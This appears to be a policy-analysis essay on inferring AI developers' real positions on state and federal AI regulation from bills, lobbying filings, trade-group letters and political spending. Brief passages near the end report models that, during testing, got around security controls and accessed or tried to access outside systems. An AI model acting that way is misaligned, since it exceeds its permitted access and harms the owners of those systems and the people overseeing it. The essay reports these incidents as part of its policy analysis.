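Comparing the July bill with the November outline is a better way than any earlier comparison to tell whether companies object to what rules require or to which governments may regulate. The EU Code and SB 53 come from different governments and carry different penalties, and SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in nearly every duty. The July bill and the November outline share a legislature, a sponsor and most of their duties, and differ mainly in whether states may go further.

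In a hypothetical case, Company X finds the federal duties expensive, while Company Y doesn't mind them much but expects state legislatures to keep adding more.

| Invented burden points | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duties | 9 | 5 |
| Stricter state rules that a floor would allow | 1 | 4 |
| Fallback: total burden if the bill fails | 8 | 8 |
| Total under a ceiling | 9 | 5 |
| Position on a ceiling | Opposes | Backs |
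| Total under a floor | 10 | 9 |
| Position on a floor | Opposes | Opposes |

Both companies oppose the floor, but Company Y's support for the ceiling distinguishes it from Company X. Observers therefore need to know where a company that opposes a floor stood on the July bill, and most developers never stated their position publicly. Accepting a floor is informative by itself, because neither Company X nor Company Y would do it. A company that accepts one has agreed to the federal duties and to stricter state laws on top of them.

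Companies' answers will still be hard to interpret, because Trahan has changed more than the preemption clause. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version also widens the duty to report incidents. Companies would have to disclose their use of AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and submit to audits of it. A developer that uses its own models for much of its research might find those duties burdensome. It could then reject the new version because of them but publicly blame the floor, since it is easier to object to a patchwork of state laws than to an audit.

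The election makes it harder to infer companies' preferences from their positions, a problem similar to the one Broockman describes with Medicare. With Democrats about to control Congress and 30 governorships, a company may expect more state laws and less chance of a ceiling than it did in July. It might support a floor because it no longer expects anything better, or oppose one in the hope of restoring the July clause through the Senate or the White House. A company's statements from before 3 November are therefore a better guide to its preferences than its current ones.

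OpenAI's July post is mixed evidence of how the company would respond to a federal floor. Lehane warned of "policy creep", in which states add provisions until their laws no longer match, and of "mission creep", in which states take on national security decisions that federal experts should make. These are precedent and venue objections, respectively, and a floor would resolve neither. But Lehane also accepted that state laws "will not all be identical" and praised Illinois for adding audits to California's requirements, the kind of addition a floor is meant to allow. OpenAI repeated its call for federal rules in September, before a floor was on offer.

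Anthropic should find a federal floor easy to accept, since a floor would leave stricter state laws in place and Anthropic has asked Congress not to block them. A refusal would cast doubt on the company's earlier statements. Answers from Google and Microsoft would be more informative, because neither has a recorded position on SB 53.

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly by early December 2026 whether it would accept a floor. Their silence reveals little so far, since Trahan has released only a summary, not the full text. The closest thing to an industry reaction came at the 1 December panel, where Keith reported that Schruers of CCIA complained that some states require websites to verify users' ages while others limit the personal data needed to do so. A floor would not settle that kind of conflict between two strict laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information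 Center, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts between state and federal law to the courts.

A House committee could get clearer answers at a hearing by asking about Trahan's two changes separately. It could ask each developer whether it would accept the November duties with the July preemption clause, and whether it would accept the July duties with a floor. A company that accepted only the first combination would be objecting to what states may do, and one that accepted only the second would be objecting to the new federal duties.

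## Lobbying disclosures, trade associations and political spending

Google, Microsoft and most other frontier developers have not said publicly whether they would accept a federal floor, but they all lobby Congress on AI and must by law disclose some of that lobbying. Trade-group letters and campaign finance records provide more evidence. Together these sources show fairly well how much a company cares about an issue, but they show much less about what position it is lobbying for.

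### What the registers record

Companies that lobby Congress or the administration file a federal report every quarter. They give their total spending, the subjects they lobbied on, the offices they contacted and the names of their lobbyists. Many also list bills, but the form has no field for whether they supported or opposed them.

Companies must disclose how much they spend on lobbying in California each quarter, but, as KPBS's *The data center backlash is here* (2026) explains, they don't have to disclose how much they spend on each bill. Their positions appear separately in committee analyses, which list a bill's supporters and opponents. The September 2025 list for SB 53 does not include OpenAI, although the company was paying lobbyists in Sacramento that year and wrote to the governor in August.

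Lobbyists in New York report every two months which bills they work on and what their clients pay them, but most of the public evidence on who opposed the RAISE Act comes from letters and press statements. Organisations that join the EU Transparency Register report an estimated range for their yearly lobbying budget, their number of lobbying staff and the EU laws they follow, but they do not have to say what changes they want to those laws.

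A lobbying total measures how heavily a company lobbied, but not which position it took. OpenAI's spending on lobbying in California was similar in 2024 and 2025, though its approach changed. It spent nearly $140,000 in 2024, when it wrote "OPPOSE" on its letter about SB 1047, and just over $155,000 in 2025, when it asked for an exemption and avoided the word.

Lists of bills have the same weakness. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* collects bills named in earlier OpenAI filings but doesn't show which ones the company supported or opposed. They include the CREATE AI Act, which OpenAI publicly backed in 2024, and a bill by Senator John Thune on AI research, innovation and accountability.

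### One filing, line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025. In that period, Congress rejected an attempt to add a provision preempting state AI laws to the defence bill, President Trump ordered a task force to sue the states, and New York's governor signed RAISE.

| Line of the form | What OpenAI entered | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Client | Itself | The report covers its own lobbying; outside firms file separately |
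| 13. Expenses | $890,000 | An estimate for all subjects together, to the nearest $10,000 |
| 15. General issues | Computer industry, copyright, science and technology | Broad categories from a fixed list |
| 16. Specific issues | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy | No bill, no order and no mention of state law |
| 17. Offices contacted | Both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments | Which doors it knocked on, without dates or requests |
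| 18. Lobbyists | Four people, two of whom it also listed under the copyright heading | Roughly how it divided the work |

The most useful detail is probably in line 17, where OpenAI named the White House under its computer industry and science headings. Each heading covers several issues, including AI, so the form is as consistent with OpenAI asking for the December order against state laws as with it asking for help with data centres or government contracts.

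Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is much more detailed, listing a dozen numbered bills on subjects from chip exports to children's safety. Most are followed by a phrase such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The report does not name the Great American AI Act or mention preemption, although Anthropic took a public position on preemption in June, days after the draft act appeared. The company may have counted any lobbying on the draft under its general entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", so a bill's absence from a filing is not good evidence that the company ignored it.

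Lobbying filings are more informative about the people a company hires. Anthropic's (2026) report for January to March, filed in April, lists three new lobbyists. One had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate, and another had just left a job as deputy chief of staff to a House member. Anthropic also listed the Pentagon's acceptable use policy and "Supply Chain Risk" among its lobbying issues. Both were subjects of its dispute with the administration, so a good part of its Washington lobbying had nothing to do with frontier safety bills.

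### The latest figures

The federal figures below for April to June 2026 come from *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* (2026). The California figures come from a CalMatters analysis reprinted in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | California lobbying, all of 2025 |
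|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | $3.57 million | Over $3.5 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Not given |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Over $155,000 |

In the following quarter Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, both records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). With the chipmaker Nvidia, the total was $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, put the total for the same three companies at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because companies may choose among legal definitions of lobbying and Nvidia uses a different one from the other two.

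Payments to outside firms further complicate comparisons of lobbying spending. The Revolving Door Project (2026) found that in the first quarter OpenAI spent $1.02 million and paid four outside firms a total of $330,000. Adding the two figures may count some of the money twice. In California, lobbying firms' reports can instead understate companies' spending. Capitol Weekly's *Special interests spent nearly $530 million on lobbying firms this cycle* warns that these reports leave out the wages of companies' in-house lobbyists. Small differences between companies' reported spending therefore mean little.

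Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 40 times the nearly $90,000 it spent in California. This gap is weak evidence that Anthropic wants Washington, rather than the states, to set AI rules. No state sets export controls or buys AI for the Pentagon, so much of the federal total would exist whatever the company thought of state laws. A spokesperson told CalMatters that Anthropic neither supported nor opposed any specific bill in California, though the company was paying a lobbyist there.

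One bill can distort a company's lobbying total. Google spent about $10 million on lobbying in California in 2024 and $3.5 million in 2025. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but it was also fighting a bill to make technology companies fund journalism, and the reports do not show how much it spent on each.

The total also leaves out other ways of winning goodwill. In June 2025 Google gave $10,000 to a non-profit at the request of Senator Wiener, while his bill SB 53 was before the legislature. The payment doesn't mean that Google supported the bill. Meta made 34 such payments in 2025, worth $1.245 million, at the request of Governor Newsom and legislators of both parties. These payments are legal, and California requires officials to disclose them. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) counts charitable giving among the more opaque channels of corporate influence, alongside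 "dark money", political spending whose donors stay hidden.

### States where lobbyists declare a position

Many companies give money to politicians of both parties and favour moderates. They may be moderate themselves, or paying for access to people they disagree with. California and Washington records are not enough to tell which. The political scientist Sebastian Thieme tested the question using declarations from Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which require or allow lobbyists to state which side their clients take on each bill.

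Thieme (2017), in *Ideology and Extremism of Interest Groups*, compared lobbyists' declared positions with legislators' votes to place companies and legislators on one left-right scale. Roughly, a company that sides with a conservative legislator on most bills lands close to that legislator. He could then check whether companies funded politicians close to them on the scale. The data ran from 2003 to 2016 and covered almost 700 business groups and 47,000 positions on 13,000 versions of bills, according to the Public Affairs Council's *‘Sophisticated Strategies’ Drive PAC Giving* (2019).

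Thieme found that most corporations and trade groups declared more conservative positions on bills than their donations implied. For example, a company might agree with a conservative legislator on nine of ten bills and with a moderate on five, but give most of its donations to the moderate.

Meta's political spending in California looks similar. In July 2025 it put $20 million into a new committee to support candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. A month later it gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 legislators of both parties. The July contribution was more than 70 times as large as the August donations combined, which on their own would suggest a bipartisan company with no obvious quarrel with a Democratic legislature.

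Thieme's result does not show that every company is secretly more hostile to AI rules than it admits. His left-to-right scale combines bills on every subject, and support for frontier safety laws does not closely follow party lines. The Illinois House, for example, passed SB 315 unanimously. The gap may also be specific to business or to those three states. Furnas and Lorenz scored over 2,600 interest groups of all kinds by their positions on bills in Congress and found little conservative skew overall.

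Declarations are also limited because, as Broockman described, a company can choose its declared position strategically too. They would still help. If California had required lobbyists to declare a side, OpenAI would have had to pick a label for SB 53, even if only "neutral", and researchers would not need five methods to work out where it stood.

### Documents from Brussels

Private papers give a closer view of what a company asked for than any lobbying register does. In June 2023 *TIME* reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They showed that OpenAI had argued to European officials in September 2022 that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. A high-risk label would have brought strict duties under the draft AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on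 AI risk, OpenAI argued that such models should be exempt from those duties unless someone adapted them for a specific use, and also sought to delay transparency requirements and limit liability for general-purpose models.

In May 2023, a month before *TIME*'s report, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI was publicly asking one government for strong rules after privately asking another for weaker ones. The contrast is slightly less damning than it sounds because the two statements were eight months apart, with ChatGPT released in between, and because the European label could have covered every general-purpose model, while Altman was talking about the most powerful ones.

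In comparing Europe with California, the timing of the European papers matters more than their tone. OpenAI tried to narrow the AI Act in 2022, when it was still a draft, and opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when it was still a bill. It signed the EU Code only in 2025, when the Act was law and refusing would have made compliance harder. If the fair comparison is between rules that could still be changed, OpenAI resisted both, as one would expect from a company whose position depends mainly on what happens if it refuses. This weakens the idea that OpenAI accepts rules from the EU that it rejects from California.

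Google followed the same pattern. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against classing general-purpose models as high-risk, and in 2025 it signed the Code. Meta also lobbied for lighter rules and an exemption for open-source models, but declined to sign.

The companies kept lobbying while experts drafted the Code. In the opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission had given a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, while nearly 1,000 other participants waited. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, knows the institution well, but the piece reproduces no documents and describes the companies' requests only as pressure for a weaker Code.

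They also point out that Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text existed, that it would not sign. This makes the July refusal look less like a judgment of particular clauses. It could have been a bargaining threat or a signal to a White House that disliked European rules. But Meta had seen drafts by February, so it may have disliked what it read.

Nemitz and Oueslati expect American judges to treat failure to follow the Code as evidence of negligence when a model causes harm. If they are right, fear of lawsuits would give a company a reason to sign the Code, even if the same fear led it to oppose a state bill. Their prediction is untested, but it is another reason not to treat a signature as proof that a company isn't worried about liability.

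### Letters from trade associations

On 6 September 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 on behalf of 14 organisations. They included CCIA, TechNet, the National Venture Capital Association and the Civil Justice Association of California, which focuses on lawsuits.

The Chamber's letter is much blunter about liability than OpenAI's. The Chamber complains of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" and compares a developer to an engine maker held responsible for every car built with its engine. It also objects to the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers, which OpenAI's letter did not mention. The engine comparison overstates the bill, which required developers to take reasonable care but did not make them guarantors. The Chamber evidently knew this, since it calls "reasonable care" too vague in the same letter.

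The Chamber's position on whether AI rules should be state or federal is mixed. It calls for federal solutions to a global problem, but it also tells Newsom that "we would even support doing something similar in California" the following year, through an executive order or a bill based on federal safety standards. It would not have offered that if it opposed all state regulation of frontier models. An earlier leaflet to legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, makes no such offer and argues that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. The difference is most likely due to the audience. Legislators were about to vote, so the Chamber gave them a reason to vote no. Newsom had talked about the dangers of both over-regulating and doing nothing, so it gave him a way to veto the bill without seeming to abandon the issue.

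Such a letter may sometimes give the members' candid view, which no company wants to sign, but it is hard to know which members it represents. CCIA and Tech:NYC, a New York technology group, both opposed RAISE in 2025. In its table, the Future of Life Institute records that Meta opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups", but for Google it records only that groups with ties to the company did so. Both entries cover the same CCIA letter requesting a veto.

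Meta's ties are somewhat closer. The Institute describes it as a co-founder of Tech:NYC and also cites the AI Alliance, a third group that wrote to state leaders to oppose the bill. Three associations taking the same side is better evidence than one, but none of the letters shows whether Meta asked for it, agreed to it or merely paid its dues.

In Illinois, a trade association and the largest developers disagreed in public. On 20 May 2026, TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that SB 315 would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Springfield Business Journal reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, including its audit requirement. If either company belongs to TechNet, the episode shows that an association can oppose a bill its best-known frontier developers want, presumably because other members disagree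 with them. If neither belongs, TechNet's opposition is not evidence of their views.

A company is responsible for its trade association's position to the extent that it could have changed that position or publicly disowned it. A founder or major funder of a small group is much more responsible than one of dozens of members in an association that covers everything from payroll software to airlines. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed SB 315, so TechNet's position on the bill can't be taken as theirs. When a company leaves its association to speak for it, its own position is unclear, and a bill's sponsor who receives a trade-group letter can fairly ask each large member whether it agrees.

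### Super PACs and company committees

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Several groups formed around AI policy for the 2026 elections.

| Group | Main funders | Raised | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $125 million | Candidates who favour a national AI framework |
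| Public First Action | Anthropic, about half | $80 million | Candidates who favour more federal oversight of AI |
| Meta's California committee | Meta | $20 million | State candidates who favour fewer AI regulations |
| California Leads | Meta and Google, $5 million each; the investor SV Angel | Over $10 million | State elections |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) gives the first two totals. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes how Leading the Future works through two other committees, one for each party, and an affiliated non-profit.

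By late October, groups that wanted looser AI rules had spent about $36 million on federal candidates, and groups that wanted tighter oversight had spent about $25.6 million, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026). Those counts end a little over a week before the 3 November vote, so the final totals will be higher. In California, Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that technology interests had supplied at least 20 per cent of contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races. Their count includes Uber and a cryptocurrency billionaire, so it does not measure spending on AI policy.

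The side opposing AI regulation had more money, but these figures contradict the common complaint that it had all of it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic alone has given about $40 million to Public First Action. That is roughly seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The first $20 million was a separate gift, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February.

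Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is strong evidence of its position because the group backs candidates who want more regulation, which would bind Anthropic too. Its opposition to the 2025 moratorium was strong evidence for the same reason. Part of the appeal may well be that rules drafted around Anthropic's existing practices would burden its rivals more, but that would still imply that the company finds those rules tolerable.

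Leading the Future's largest known campaign was against Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored RAISE and then ran for Congress. Its committee for Democratic races, Think Big, spent over $8 million to defeat him, and he lost. That is more than a fifth of what groups favoring looser rules had spent on federal candidates by late October. The first ads ran in December 2025, while Governor Hochul was deciding what to do with RAISE, and Transformer reported shortly afterwards that she was considering a weaker version. The ads may have influenced her, but they followed months of lobbying and could easily have had no effect.

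Most of the money probably came after she signed RAISE, when defeating Bores could no longer change the law. Spending that much against the author of one state law makes most sense as a warning to other legislators, which would reflect an objection to the precedent, or as a way to keep him from writing a federal law. Catherine Bracy, who runs a group that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that a large campaign fund has a "chilling effect" on legislators even when nobody spends it against them. Leading the Future's side had raised $125 million and put less than a third of it into races.

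The group's political spending is ambiguous evidence of its views on regulation. In May 2026 it backed Representative Jay Obernolte in his primary and called him a proven legislative champion, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported. Weeks later Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill, which combined binding duties with preemption. The endorsement suggests only weakly that the group accepts some regulation, because it came before the draft was released and the group may have backed him for his views on other issues. Scripps News also noted that the group's spending clustered in states such as Georgia and Texas, where companies are building data centres. Donors there may have cared more about electricity and land than about frontier safety.

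### Whether an executive's money counts

OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* commits the company to supporting state efforts to align around frameworks such as SB 53. OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC that campaigns against a patchwork of state AI rules. Critics think the super PAC reflects OpenAI's real position and the agenda is public relations.

The case for that view is serious. Brockman's donations cost far more than publishing a policy page. He co-founded OpenAI, signed the White House accord for the company, and has a fortune that depends on its success. Leading the Future aims for a national framework in place of state rules, which OpenAI also requested from the White House in March 2025. Research on executives also supports this view. Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* (2020) describes work by the economist Edoardo Teso, who found that corporate leaders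 are more likely to give to members of Congress who sit on committees that matter to their firms.

The reply is that Brockman and his wife gave their own money, and that OpenAI's board did not vote on it. Executives have their own political views, and *Avenues of influence*, an academic article on giving by directors and executives, treats it as an open question whether they donate for their companies or as "concerned citizens". Elon Musk is the clearest example of why an executive's donations may not show a company's position. He was the largest individual donor of the 2026 elections, with $446 million, more than three times what Leading the Future raised. Nobody could infer xAI's view of SB 53 from those donations, because Musk's politics also cover immigration, taxes and much else.

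Brockman's giving to Leading the Future is more informative than Musk's, because the group works on a single subject and that subject is his company's business. It is reasonable to count it as moderate evidence that OpenAI's leadership wants state AI laws displaced. Meta and Anthropic spent company money, so their spending can be attributed directly to the companies. A committee that Anthropic set up in April falls between personal and company giving. It will give to candidates of both parties from voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year, and by Thieme's evidence its choice of candidates will be a poor guide to what the company wants.

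Even if Brockman's donations reveal OpenAI's real position, they do little to explain the reasons for it, since all four objections are compatible with wanting a federal ceiling. Despite its title, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) offers another explanation, that the constant in OpenAI's conduct is "who holds the pen". On this view, the company accepts state or federal rules that it has helped to write and resists the others. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI influenced the California and New York laws, which fits, as does the history of carmakers and climate rules. But a company will usually find a rule it helped to write cheaper and less risky too, so the pattern is hard to distinguish from an ordinary objection to cost or liability.

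## OpenAI's change of position between 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's statements are a better guide than its president's donations to whether it simply backs the rules it helped write. In March 2025, the company wanted relief from state rules on frontier safety. By September 2026, it had endorsed seven state AI bills and was asking Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning.

Comparing one company with itself avoids some of the problems of a matched pair. Chris Lehane even wrote or gave most of OpenAI's statements on both dates. But the laws, the models and the politics all changed in those eighteen months, so the comparison is better evidence that OpenAI changed its position than of why it did.

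### From an exemption to seven endorsements

| Date | OpenAI's position on state rules |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Congress should exempt companies that cooperate voluntarily with federal testers |
| August 2025 | California should treat companies that sign the EU Code or a federal testing agreement as compliant |
| February 2026 | Illinois should pass SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability |
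| May 2026 | Illinois should pass SB 315, with its yearly audits, and drop the liability shield |
| 3 June 2026 | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 are good models; Congress should displace such laws once it has a framework of its own |
| 28 August 2026 | California should enact SB 1119, on children's use of chatbots |
| 9 September 2026 | California should also enact SB 813, AB 1405 and AB 1864, and Congress should make frontier safety rules mandatory |

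Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism". Large states pass matching laws that amount to a national standard in practice, which Congress later adopts. In a Politico interview published on 20 May, Lehane said the plan copied the technology industry's work on data privacy (Bordelon, 2026, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). Lobbyists had won near-identical privacy laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one.

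Lehane also told Bordelon why OpenAI had not simply fought the state bills. He said California, New York and Illinois were "deep blue states" that would regulate anyway, and the only question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. In the earlier model's terms, OpenAI's fallback had changed. If it defeated a mild bill, it could no longer expect to have no law, and might get a harsher one. NAM's position on Medicare changed for the same reason after the 1964 election, though its members' goals had not changed.

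OpenAI kept asking Congress to preempt state laws, but it became willing to accept much more in exchange. In 2025 it offered voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 it supported preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" with a comprehensive federal framework in place, and said this framework should require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models (OpenAI, 2026).

Two of the seven endorsements are less informative than they appear. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and RAISE. But while SB 53 was still a bill, the company asked for an exemption and registered no position. It clearly stated its support for both laws only after they passed, when support is weak evidence of what a company wanted. Its endorsement of SB 315 is stronger evidence because it came about a week before the Illinois Senate voted.

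### The four California bills

| Bill | Who has new duties | Main requirement | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A state agency, and verifiers that seek its approval | The agency must approve independent organisations that can assess AI models | Signed 9 September |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state from January 2029 and meet rules on independence | Signed 9 September |
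| SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots, including OpenAI | Check users' ages, assess risks, undergo independent audits, and notify parents in some cases of threatened self-harm | Signed 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Makers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that produce it | Screen orders and customers, or pay up to $5,000 a day | Became law 30 September |

Only SB 1119 directly binds OpenAI. SB 813 and AB 1405 decide who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill as a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

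OpenAI also waited to endorse the four bills until the legislature had passed them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day Lehane announced the company's support. The endorsements could have helped persuade the governor, but they came too late to affect the legislature's votes.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past, without saying which. Committee records suggest these were SB 813 and AB 1864. OpenAI is not listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 813 in the record of 1 July (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) or of AB 1864 in the June record (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). So it seems to have gone from taking no public position on these two bills to supporting them, which is a smaller change than dropping opposition.

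The bills also changed. The April 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The bill no longer included that immunity when OpenAI endorsed it. AB 1864 became stricter, with its maximum fine rising from $1,000 a day in the June version to $5,000 in the final one, which CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) summarises. If OpenAI had wanted only protection from lawsuits, it should have preferred the earlier version of SB 813.

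### Five explanations

In the earlier model, a company backs a rule if its burdens from compliance cost (C), liability (L), precedent (P) and venue (V) add up to less than its fallback (F). Each explanation below changes a different term in that model.

| Explanation | What changes | What OpenAI should do if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Following SB 53 made similar laws cheap | C falls | Back close copies of SB 53 and resist new duties |
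| Models became much more capable (OpenAI's stated reason) | F rises, because having no rules is more dangerous | Back stricter rules soon after the jump, as other developers do the same |
| Its own models caused security incidents | F rises, because public alarm makes a harsher law likelier | Change position after the incidents, above all on rules about such incidents |
| State laws put pressure on Congress | P turns into a benefit | Back state laws until Congress acts, then ask Congress to displace them |
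| Matching state laws ended the patchwork | C and P fall | Back matching laws and resist the first law of a new kind |

### Timing

OpenAI changed its position in two stages, and the same explanation may not cover both. By mid-May 2026, it had endorsed SB 315 and Lehane was promoting reverse federalism. At that point, SB 53 had been in force for more than four months, New York had adopted much of its wording, and Congress had twice refused to block state laws. Low compliance costs, pressure on Congress and the end of the patchwork of state laws are all explanations consistent with this timing.

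Lehane's stated reason fits OpenAI's September position better. He wrote that the company had backed some of the four California bills after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". His evidence included OpenAI's new Astra model and research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He gave this reason for the California bills, so it does not justify the company's earlier change on SB 315. But Bordelon noted in May that new models could already fuel destructive cyberattacks, so worry about capabilities may have played some part then too.

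OpenAI's stated reason explains its support for AB 1864 less well than the bill's subject suggests. The bill guards against people using AI to help make a biological weapon. The Senate committee's analysis cites a 2025 preprint in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to back the bill by the June hearing, when Anthropic was already listed as a supporter. Large organisations can be slow to act on evidence, but the delay makes a sudden jump a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's support.

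The security incidents came later in the summer, so they can't explain the change in May. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes METR's investigation of one of them, an attack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI on a model from the family involved in the attack.

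The incidents do closely fit one of Lehane's September proposals. He wanted a law requiring companies to notify another organisation promptly in writing if, during development or testing, a model got around its security controls and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI had already asked California for such a rule. SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents to the state, but not to tell the organisation whose systems a model entered. A company might propose the rule to limit the political damage from embarrassing incidents, or because it had learned from them.

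### Whether the new duties added anything

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 is the strongest evidence that low compliance costs do not fully explain OpenAI's change of position. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required similar audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In May 2026 OpenAI supported SB 315, which required audits two years earlier than SB 53 would have, even though no other state law had required it to prepare for them.

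Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the audits, Politico reported. Calvin had little reason to flatter the company, which had subpoenaed him the previous year over his work on California's frontier AI law.

SB 1119 added less to what OpenAI already did. In its August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) supported the bill's duties and said ChatGPT for Teens already met several of them through parental controls, notifications to parents in high-risk situations and stronger default protections on subjects such as self-harm. The bill's independent audits went beyond any existing practice the letter described.

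SB 1119 is weak evidence about OpenAI's view of state frontier laws. Lawmakers named the bill after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that his parents sued OpenAI. Opposing the bill would have badly damaged the company's reputation. The bill's duties also fall outside frontier safety, and Lehane had written in July that states should keep experimenting with youth protection even when Washington took the lead on frontier models.

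SB 813 and AB 1405 count against the patchwork explanation. The state called them the first standards of their kind in the country, so no other U.S. standards matched them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, saying that a California-specific regime could add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). TechNet made a similar complaint about SB 813 and pointed to different schemes in Ohio and Connecticut.

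OpenAI had used the patchwork argument as recently as July, but in September Lehane wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place." The two laws place little burden on a developer, so a company could easily ignore the mismatch between them and still object to one in a bill with heavier duties. The laws may even help OpenAI, which will need competent auditors by 2028 to comply with the Illinois law.

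The best explanation for OpenAI's choice of frontier bills is that it wants to put pressure on Congress. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments and that California could help "in the absence of federal action". AB 1864 is almost a literal example of reverse federalism. It turns federal guidance into state law by making DNA companies follow a screening framework from September 2024, which grew out of a Biden executive order that President Trump had already revoked.

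OpenAI's timing also suggests that it had Congress in mind. It published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, notes that this was the day after a White House order on AI security and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. In the blueprint, OpenAI proposed codifying the three state laws, one of which, SB 315, the governor had not yet signed.

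### What other developers did

If greater capabilities or public alarm caused OpenAI's change, other frontier developers should have changed their positions too, and Anthropic did. In 2024 it argued that industry, government and academia should develop a system of outside testing by trial and error before the law required one. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", and compared the agency he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. The Assembly committee quotes both positions in its analysis of SB 813.

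Anthropic was friendlier to state regulation to begin with, though. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill became law and opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Its change of position supports the idea of a shared cause, but that cause alone doesn't explain why OpenAI's position changed more.

Google, Meta and Microsoft appear on neither committee list, though they worked with the same technology in the same political climate. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Meta's models, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, had accessed or tried to access outside systems during testing. Shared events therefore did not lead every developer to endorse these bills publicly. The lists omit private conversations and late endorsements, including OpenAI's own, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

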